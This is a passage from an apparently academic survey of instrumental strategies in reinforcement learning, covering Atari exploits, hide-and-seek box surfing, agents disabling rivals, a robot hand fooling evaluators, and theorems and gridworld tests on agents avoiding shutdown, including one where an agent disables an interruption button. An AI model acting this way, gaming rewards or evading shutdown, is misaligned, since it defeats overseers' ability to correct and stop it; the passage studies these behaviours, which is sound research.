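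Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two odd strategies in the Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. They trained their networks with an evolution strategy, a method that does not estimate the value of states. Each round tests 798 random variations of the network's weights in the game, then moves the weights towards the 50 that scored best.

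One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to regain the lost life and repeat the process. The jump is an instrumental strategy because the agent loses a life by jumping and gains points only when the enemy dies. It is also reward hacking if the designer wanted an agent that completes levels, but not if the designer wanted a high score.

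Another agent finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, but the researchers could not explain why. Exploiting this bug is clearly reward hacking, but the agent did not do it reliably. In 30 test games that differed only in how they began, the same network got a low score in 22. It averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while agents from the other two training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. A video of a successful game would therefore give a misleading idea of both the agent and the training method if viewed alone.

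Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe a strategy in the game Alien that resembles fetching the key to open the chest. The agent captured an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them for points. But it could not detect when the invincibility ended, so it may have learned a high-scoring routine without tracking the condition that made it work.

Krakovna and colleagues place such surprises on a spectrum. Move 37, an unexpected and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, is at the welcome end, and the flipped brick is at the other. They know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise. They argue that if Atari games serve only to test learning algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole has passed the test.

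### Testing the Breakout tunnel

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a DQN agent averaged about 401 points, compared with about 32 for a professional games tester. They also reported that the agent dug a tunnel through one side of the wall and sent the ball behind it, where the ball bounced around and knocked out many bricks in quick succession. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* listed this among the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

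Digging the tunnel is not reward hacking, because clearing bricks is the point of the game. Whether it is an instrumental strategy is harder to say. The bricks in the tunnel earn points like any others, and an agent that happened to keep hitting the ball to the same side would dig a tunnel by accident. The digging is instrumental only if the agent does it because of what comes afterwards. Value learning could produce this behavior, since an open tunnel leads to a burst of reward and so should have a high value, as holding the key does. But a video of the agent playing cannot confirm that this is why it digs.

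Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, rebuilt Breakout so that they could edit the board in the middle of a game. They trained one PPO agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short, and ran 30 trials to see how quickly the agent hit the remaining brick. An agent that looked for tunnels should have finished any of them quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. Each agent sent the ball to much the same place whatever the board looked like. The 10-million-step agent sent it to the right side, and the 50-million-step agent sent it to the centre column. They rejected the hypothesis that the agents looked for tunnels and concluded that their agents were good at making only one specific tunnel.

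In *Toybox*, a follow-up from the same group, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) reported a similar result for a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the next column and some bricks at the upper left a little more slowly. The remaining bricks all took about the same time. The researchers would have expected a symmetrical pattern if the agent had been able to build tunnels in general.

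Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined a different kind of evidence, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Researchers can find these parts by blurring or masking one at a time. When an A2C agent played Breakout, the map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which could suggest that the agent was aiming for it. But the highlight grew weaker when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left and stronger when they moved them to the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not produce a mirrored map. The highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels.

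The researchers ran two more tests on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure, so they replaced it with false numbers. Random values and frequent resets to zero hurt the agent's play much more than a frozen score or one that counted down, but the score's saliency hardly differed between these conditions. The agent's play depended on the display in some way, but the saliency map did not show how. They also tested their impression that enemies were more salient when close to the agent. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

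Such mistakes are easy to publish. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 of the 46 came with further evidence.

None of these experiments used Mnih and colleagues' original agent, so they do not show that its tunnel was an accident. An agent that always digs in the same place may still do so because of the bricks it can then reach. The edited boards were unfamiliar, and an agent might value the tunnel it knows without recognising one elsewhere. But the tests are strong evidence against the common interpretation that such agents understand what a tunnel is for and will exploit one wherever it appears. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' evolution strategy also produced a Breakout agent that made a hole at one side and shot the ball through it,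 but the same network quickly lost from other starting conditions. The behaviour in the familiar video can therefore come from a fragile policy, and from a training method that never estimates the value of an open tunnel.

Pong provides a clearer example of an agent relying on the wrong thing. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which saliency maps of Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, and they played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. One such change freezes the opponent whenever the ball moves towards the agent, which makes the game no harder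 for a player who watches the ball.

Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to 15 Atari games, mostly intended as simplifications, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original games scored higher on 13 of the 15 altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents tested, lost more than half its performance on 10. The researchers conclude that such agents systematically rely on shortcuts. A drop in score shows that a strategy fails to carry over, but it does not by itself identify the shortcut, since a network may also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. The Pong experiment is more informative because its change tests one particular explanation.

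### Counting the uneventful runs

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains a public catalogue of specification gaming. It had 30 examples in April 2018 and about 60 two years later. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and she checks that it fits the definition and is not merely surprising. The catalogue is useful for finding ways a reward can go wrong, but not for estimating how often they happen, because it doesn't include agents that behaved as intended.

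The number of entries also depends on publicity. According to a comment on *specification gaming examples in ai*, a forum post linking to the catalogue, recent attention to the list had brought in new submissions. Growth in the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is becoming more common.

The same problem exists within a single project, because a researcher who picks the most interesting agent from a batch of training runs may be showing an exception. OpenAI did not report how many of its training runs ended with a boat circling in the lagoon. Random seeds can make a large difference. When Tosch and colleagues trained ten copies of an agent with each of three algorithms, one copy averaged less than 2 points in Breakout in every trial.

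Even a typical video can fit several explanations. In one of the catalogue's best-known cases, from 2017, human evaluators watched clips of a simulated robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be holding the object. Evaluators may have approved of clips in which the hand happened to cover the object, and training may then have made those positions more common. This explanation doesn't require the agent to represent people or cameras. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", which might suggest that it represented what the evaluator could see. If the agent could observe the camera's position, an experimenter could move the camera and see whether the hand moved into the new line of sight.

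A single well-documented case still proves that a failure is possible, and a varied collection makes it harder to dismiss each one as an obvious oversight. Krakovna and colleagues also argue that better algorithms will find loopholes that weaker ones miss, so writing correct rewards will become more important as algorithms improve. The boat calculation makes this plausible, since a better learner would only circle more efficiently. To test this claim, researchers would need to choose tasks in advance, train many agents of different strengths on each, and report every run, including those in which nothing unexpected happened.

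## Strategies that arise when agents compete

Competition can keep producing new sub-goals because each agent's opponents are part of the problem it faces, and they change as they learn. An agent that trains alone faces the same problem throughout training. When agents compete, an intermediate state that was useless early in training can become valuable because an opponent has discovered a new trick, even though the reward function has not changed.

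### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, several movable boxes and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. On each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

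A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. The agents learned by PPO, playing against copies of themselves, and went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building shelters from boxes and walls, and locking the boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
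| Moving a ramp to the shelter and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the shelter on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building a shelter | Hiders | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, a 2019 news report in Quanta Magazine. According to the report, the first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who then suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn.

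Box surfing surprised Baker and colleagues. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the hiders' shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. Baker and colleagues list surfing among several exploits of the simulator. In another, hiders fled the arena behind a shield of boxes. Surfing is a borderline case of reward hacking because the seekers did find the hiders, as the designers intended, but in a way the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

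Progress depended heavily on the scale of training. With the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play per update, the agents took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Agents trained with larger batches reached it much sooner, and those trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never did. The graphs show the sequence in three independent runs of the standard version, whereas many case reports rely on one striking run.

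### Work done before the scoring starts

Ramp defence is better evidence of an instrumental strategy than the Breakout tunnel, because digging the tunnel itself earned points. Hiders move and lock the ramps during the preparation phase, when they receive no reward. If reward strengthened these actions in training, it must have come after that phase.

Locking the ramps became valuable to the hiders once the seekers learned to use them. Suppose the hiders have built a good shelter and the seekers don't yet know how to use ramps. The hiders stay out of sight for all 144 scored steps and collect 144 points, whether or not they have locked the ramps. Now suppose the seekers learn to use an unlocked ramp to get in halfway through. The hiders collect 72 points and then lose 72, for a total of zero. Locking the ramps would now be worth 144 points to them, even though the reward is the same as before.

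Agents can learn this despite the delay. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so at the start of the game the first scored step still counts for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 83%, of its full value. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.9, it would count for about 0.004%, and agents would have almost no reason to prepare.

A simpler arena had a single room with one or two doors and a ramp that could not be locked. Hiders trained there learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors with boxes. In both arenas, hiders learned to keep ramps from the seekers, and their method depended on which actions were available. This makes it unlikely that dragging ramps to the edge was a side effect of something else. However, the hiders in each arena were different agents, so the comparison doesn't show that any one agent would switch methods if the locks stopped working.

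It also doesn't show whether a locked ramp is a persistent target. A good test would make the ramps visibly useless, for example by removing all the boxes and interior walls so there is nothing to climb over, and see whether trained hiders still lock them. This would be better than pitting the hiders against seekers that had never learned to use ramps. The seekers are frozen during the preparation phase, so the hiders can't tell what kind they face, and even a hider whose only goal was to stay hidden would do well to lock the ramps.

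### Removing a rival

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind had already studied a simpler kind of interference in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained pairs of DQN agents in a gridworld game called Gathering. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Neither hitting nor removing the rival earns a reward.

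Whether firing is worthwhile depends on how many apples grow. Suppose an agent can collect at most 10 apples in 100 steps, and removing its rival takes 10 steps it could have spent collecting. If 10 apples grow every 100 steps, two peaceful agents get 5 each. Removing the rival for 25 steps then gains an agent 1.25 apples, but it loses 0.5 in the time spent firing. If 15 apples grow, peaceful agents get 7.5 each, so the same removal gains about 0.6 apples and loses 0.75. Removing the rival for 50 steps doubles the gain, which makes firing worthwhile again. If 20 or more apples grow, each agent is already collecting as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains nothing.

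The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. After 40 million steps of training, they fired more often where apples were scarcer or a removed rival stayed out longer. Leibo and colleagues measured the number of shots per step while both agents were in play. Some of these shots were random, because even at the end of training the agents chose one of eight actions at random on a tenth of their steps. That accounts for about one shot in 80 steps in every condition, so it can't explain the differences.

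They then took aggressive agents from the harsh settings and peaceful ones from the easy settings and played them against each other. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones, but each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none. Firing the beam therefore increased the number of apples an agent collected, as it must if firing is an instrumental strategy.

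The second game, Wolfpack, rewards cooperation instead. Two wolves chase prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. Sometimes they met first, then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. Waiting is also instrumental, because it earns nothing itself and puts off a smaller reward that the wolf could have taken at once.

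Agents with a higher discount factor fired more in Gathering and hunted alone more in Wolfpack. Those with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and that hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. Agents with larger networks were better able to learn the harder strategy in each game, whether it was hostile or cooperative. Agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from fired less, probably because it helped them more with dodging than with aiming. So an agent may fail to adopt a profitable instrumental strategy because it can't learn to carry it out.

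*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes a related game with twelve agents, only one of which had the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory and drive the others out of it. It roamed over less of the map than the others but collected more apples, and it generally kept a healthy stock in its territory while they overharvested theirs. Controlling territory and disabling rivals are ways of gaining power over future rewards, and researchers have also proved theorems about the tendency to seek such power.

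These results have an advantage over most case reports because the experimenters varied the conditions that made the beam useful, and the agents' behaviour changed accordingly. But as with the two hide-and-seek arenas, they trained new agents for each condition. The results therefore show which strategies training favours in a given environment, but not whether an agent trained where apples were scarce would stop firing once they became plentiful.

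### Capture the Flag and learned rewards

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and played on randomly generated maps. In a tournament, they won more often than strong human players.

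The agents learned to defend their home base, to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, and to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear there, a strategy familiar to human players. Because the maps changed from game to game, these strategies cannot have been memorised routes, as the Breakout tunnel may have been.

Jaderberg and colleagues identified such behaviours automatically. They cut games into two-second clips and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could see its teammate and whether it was in the opponents' base. A neural network compressed each clip into a short list of numbers, and a second algorithm sorted the clips into 32 clusters. The researchers then counted how often each type of clip occurred at different stages of training. Waiting at the opponents' base appeared early. Following a teammate became common midway through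 training and then almost disappeared, while defending the home base was most prominent towards the end.

Naming the clusters still required human judgement. A clip in the cluster "opponent base camping" shows an agent lingering near the place where the flag will appear. Saying that the agent is waiting for the flag is an interpretation, though a plausible one. An experimenter could test it by making the flag reappear somewhere else, in view of the agent, and checking whether the agent still lingered at the old spot.

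In Jaderberg and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiments, agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, because a game involves 4,500 actions and gives a single result. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards and penalties for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having an opponent capture its team's flag. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise these internal rewards. Meanwhile, an evolutionary process compared the 30 agents by how often they won, replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and sometimes changed the size of a copied reward by 20%. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg made the same distinction between a designer's measure of success and the reward an agent learns from.

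So the agents did not have to discover that flags are useful for winning. The designers had chosen the 13 events and decided which were good and which bad, and evolution adjusted only how much each one counted. Early in training, agents received a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Waiting in the opponents' base brought no reward itself, so it was instrumental, but it led to a pick-up that was rewarded immediately. Later, the internal penalty for an opponent's capture doubled, and defence of the home base became more common. That defence looks more like a response to a penalty that evolution had favoured than a sub-goal the agents found in trying to win.

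Learning from victory alone is still difficult. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) reports that a reward only for winning is too sparse and destabilises training, so the study also rewards an agent for increasing its lead. Baker and colleagues needed no such additions in hide-and-seek, but their agents received a reward on every scored step, which is much more frequent feedback than one result per game.

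### What statistics add to videos

Counting how often agents use a strategy during training shows when it started and how common it is, whereas a video shows only that an agent can do it. A video of the finished Capture the Flag agent, for example, would probably not have shown that it once habitually followed its teammates. Scores are a poor substitute for these counts, because competing sides can both improve without either gaining points. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

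Baker and colleagues therefore recorded how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked, separately for the preparation phase and the rest of the game. Hiders moved and locked boxes much more during preparation once they learned to build shelters, and they locked still more once they had to prevent surfing. These measurements support the account in the videos, but the distance a box moved doesn't show where an agent took it or why. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the hiders divided the work, but two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one.

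Researchers who choose what to count may find only what they expect. To avoid this, *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used an algorithm to group recordings of play without labels or rewards. In a simple world with three hills, the algorithm separated training runs whose agents earned similar rewards but went to different hills. The paper then applied it to a mix of 400 recordings from four saved versions of the hide-and-seek agents, which OpenAI had labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. The resulting clusters corresponded well to these labels. This confirms that the four versions behaved differently, but not that the labels describe the differences correctly, because each label applied to a whole version.

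Measures of this kind are now common. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides faster versions of games descended from Gathering, including one in which agents can use a beam to guard rooms full of apples. Each game has its own measure of cooperation, such as the number of apples left to regrow, because reward alone does not capture how agents behave.

### Opponents and objects

OpenAI's researchers supplied the boxes, ramps and lock action, and the preparation phase gave hiders time to use them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the available strategies were limited and that agents probably would not go beyond the six. Agents got through only four stages when the arena had no walls, and only two when each side also had just one agent. In some of these simpler versions, hiders carried boxes around as shields and never built shelters.

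In one variant of hide-and-seek, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. As in Gathering, agents learned to disable their rivals because it protected their reward, even though they weren't rewarded for the disabling itself.

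Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward counted only new box positions, but much less when it counted anything new they observed. In neither case did they build anything like a shelter. But removing the opponents also meant replacing the reward, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

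*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) trained some simulated drones alone and others in pairs, using the same reward. A drone earned 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind its rival and 50 for finishing a lap first. On the harder track with obstacles, the drone trained alone completed none of its 50 three-lap runs. Drones trained in pairs learned to fly the same track and won 91% of their races on average against drones trained by other methods. The researchers still set the gates as sub-goals, but the opponent alone accounts for the difference in results between the two training methods.

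A trained drone also slowed down when its rival crashed. Its average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. Flying fast increases the risk of a crash, and with no rival left the drone could collect its rewards without taking that risk. It could observe its rival's position and speed, so it had the information it needed to adjust. The same trained agent largely dropped a risky behaviour once that behaviour no longer served a purpose, as one would hope to see with an instrumental strategy. The evidence for blocking is weaker. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide at a gate and forced its rival into the frame, but a single manoeuvre could have been an accident.

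### Little transfer to new tasks

Hide-and-seek agents coped fairly well with slightly larger games. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers added more hiders, ramps or boxes than the agents had met in training. The researchers then let the agents continue learning on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better than both untrained networks and agents trained to seek novelty on three of the tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

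The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had built shelters in millions of games learned this slightly more slowly than networks starting from scratch, and ended up no better. On both building tasks, agents saved before they had learned to use any tools did about as well as those saved later. OpenAI concluded that the agents could build shelters in hide-and-seek but could not reuse the skill elsewhere without a lot more training. The test itself may have contributed to the poor results, because the researchers reset the last layer of the network before each task, and that layer helps to turn the network's computations into actions. Even so, the hiders' shelter building seems to have depended on the game in which they learned it, unlike McGovern and Barto's doorway options, which still helped when the goal moved.

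## Whether agents learn to avoid being switched off

A switched-off agent cannot collect apples, open chests or do anything else its goal requires. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents would therefore tend to resist shutdown whatever their final goals, and would gather resources for the same reason. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental ones. Critics have answered that people who expect this are projecting human instincts onto machines.

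The hide-and-seek agents that walled in their opponents learned to protect their future rewards in one game. The claim that agents learn to avoid being switched off is far more general, because it covers nearly every reward function an agent might have. Researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim and have tested small agents in gridworlds with an off switch.

### Counting reward functions

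In a simple example, an agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, and the other two lead to rooms where the agent can stay forever. Each destination, including shutdown, gives a fixed reward on every step. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. The few steps on the way don't affect that average, so the agent goes to the destination with the highest reward.

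Now suppose the three rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each destination is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 2/3. With n rooms instead of two, it avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten rooms and 99% for a hundred.

The same count works without drawing rewards at random. Three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the three destinations in six ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent can earn more by staying on. The same holds for any three different numbers.

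Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this reasoning to a broad class of environments. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of s to an agent that acts optimally for the reward function R, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher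 of the two rewards. If the agent can still stay but must return immediately whenever it visits the neighbouring state, the power is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

The theorem compares two states by listing, for each, every pattern of later visits that some policy could produce. State y's list contains a copy of state x's if swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern available from x into one available from y. If so, then for any probabilities assigned to reward functions, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards give y more power than x as give x more power than y. A companion result covers actions. If two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other in this sense, going to the larger region is optimal for at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions as going to the smaller one.

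An agent that is shut down can only remain shut down, so any state where it can stay put offers an equivalent future. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the average-reward version of this argument to Pac-Man. Policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score. The result concerns where an agent ends up, so it can show that a robot tends not to idle in a certain spot, but not that the robot never passes through it.

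These results describe optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left trained agents for later work. They also treat shutdown as a state that keeps giving reward, which is as likely to be high as any other state's. In most training set-ups, reward stops when the episode ends, so an agent loses by stopping if every step gives a positive reward, but does best to stop at once if every step gives a negative one. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes a 2016 construction by Martin and colleagues in which all rewards are negative except for a zero after shutdown. The optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

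### From optimal agents to trained ones

Designers choose rewards for a purpose, so a count over all reward functions is weak evidence about the agents they train. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour is optimal for it in every state the agent visited during training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set of training-compatible goals.

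They then place the agent in a new state from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to unfamiliar territory with n states, again like rooms, that it can keep returning to. Rewards are never negative, and the agent gets the reward for shutting down only once.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to one of the rooms, and suppose V is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, then its reward must satisfy

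r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(room) > r(room)

Swapping the two rewards gives a new goal, under which going to the room is worth V × r(shutdown) and shutting down is worth only r(room). The first value is larger, so the agent stays on. The new goal also fits the training data, because the agent never visited either state in training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n partners that don't, one for every room, so an agent whose goal is drawn uniformly avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

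If an agent can reach a room in d steps and stay there, V is γᵈ⁻¹ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. V exceeds 1 for rooms up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. A higher discount factor therefore makes more rooms worth going to, which raises the bound.

Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that it is a severe assumption that the agent can't return to any familiar state. Gunter and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the new environment differs only slightly from the old one. Suppose that in the original environment every policy within ε of the best possible return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A tiny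 change to the environment can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

This guarantee requires a known reward function, so it doesn't protect against an agent that has learned the wrong goal. It does show that the size of the change matters. An agent that accepted shutdown in one warehouse may well accept it in a similar one. The earlier theorem applies only to situations where training did not constrain the agent's behavior.

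### The case against the random draw

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the assumption of a uniform draw. If it were true, nothing an agent learned would constrain what it wanted in states it had not visited. Thorstad gives the example of an unattended albino snake. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will walk away from it, despite never having seen one before. Under the uniform draw, a similarly trained agent would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and adding more bad options would make walking away even less likely. Thorstad argues that modern agents learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and respond to those features in new cases.

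Krakovna and Kramar's own example supports this objection. In CoinRun, a video game, agents trained with a coin at the end of every level ignore the coin when it appears elsewhere and run to the end of the level. They have learned a wrong goal that is closely related to the right one. A goal drawn uniformly at random from all the goals that fit the training data would usually have nothing to do with coins or the ends of levels.

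Rejecting the uniform draw doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown. Thorstad relies mainly on language models, which have learned from human writing about theft and much else, but an agent trained in mazes hasn't. It might carry over whatever it learned about the events that ended its episodes. It might avoid similar events if its episodes ended with falls into pits that cut off a steady reward, or seek them out if its episodes ended when it reached a goal. Thorstad allows that agents may get too little experience of shutdown requests in training, but he points out that the theorem addresses a different worry. Researchers can measure which goals agents favour when several fit their training, and these measurements are a better guide than a count of the possible goals.

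Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, using his own values as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do would create more ways to reshuffle his values into those of a criminal, but it would not make him more likely to become one.

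He also argues that the count depends on how one divides the environment into states. Suppose shutdown is a "Dreamland" of many connected states, rather than a single state, and the agent can never leave it. If the agent can stay in eight of those states, then at the junction with two rooms, randomly chosen rewards send it to Dreamland 80% of the time. If that prediction is right, designers can easily remedy shutdown avoidance by offering agents a Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all eight states as much the same as being off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

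Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence that avoids this problem. Responding to earlier work by Thorstad and by Dmitri Gallow, he compares the outcomes an agent can bring about, and their probabilities, instead of the states it can visit. By doing nothing, an agent that stays on can usually produce the same outcome as if it had been shut down. Its options then include that outcome and others, however finely one divides up the map. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose the larger set of options in such a case. Dreamland is not a counterexample, because an agent that enters it gains some possibilities and loses others.

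The result is weaker when one set merely contains a relabelled copy of the other, which is the comparison Turner and colleagues use. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C:

| Choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then take the first gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then take the second gamble | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

An agent that goes down can choose between a copy of the upper gamble, with the probabilities of A and B swapped, and one extra gamble. C has the same probability in all three gambles, so an agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down. If goals are random, these preferences are equally likely, so the extra gamble doesn't change the odds that an agent goes down.

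Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents have reason to seek power, but that it may have limited use for prediction. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and his theorems often don't rank such choices. He expects the theorems to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost complete control. Like Turner and colleagues, he assumes ignorance of the agent's goals, so his argument answers the objection about Dreamland but not the one about training.

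### A gridworld with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments for testing safety problems. In one, an agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal through a narrow corridor that contains an interruption square. Each time the agent enters that square, there is a 50% chance that the environment holds it there until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

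Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12. An agent that presses the button always reaches the goal and scores 38. An agent that takes the direct route scores 42 if nothing stops it and −100 otherwise, an average of −29. Pressing the button gives no reward in itself but raises the average score by 67 points, so it is an instrumental strategy.

Leike and colleagues wanted agents that neither sought nor avoided interruption, so they also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, that matched the reward only in uninterrupted episodes. The direct route does better on this score, 42 to 38 in this example. An agent that presses the button is also reward hacking, because it gets more reward by disabling a safeguard that the reward does not account for.

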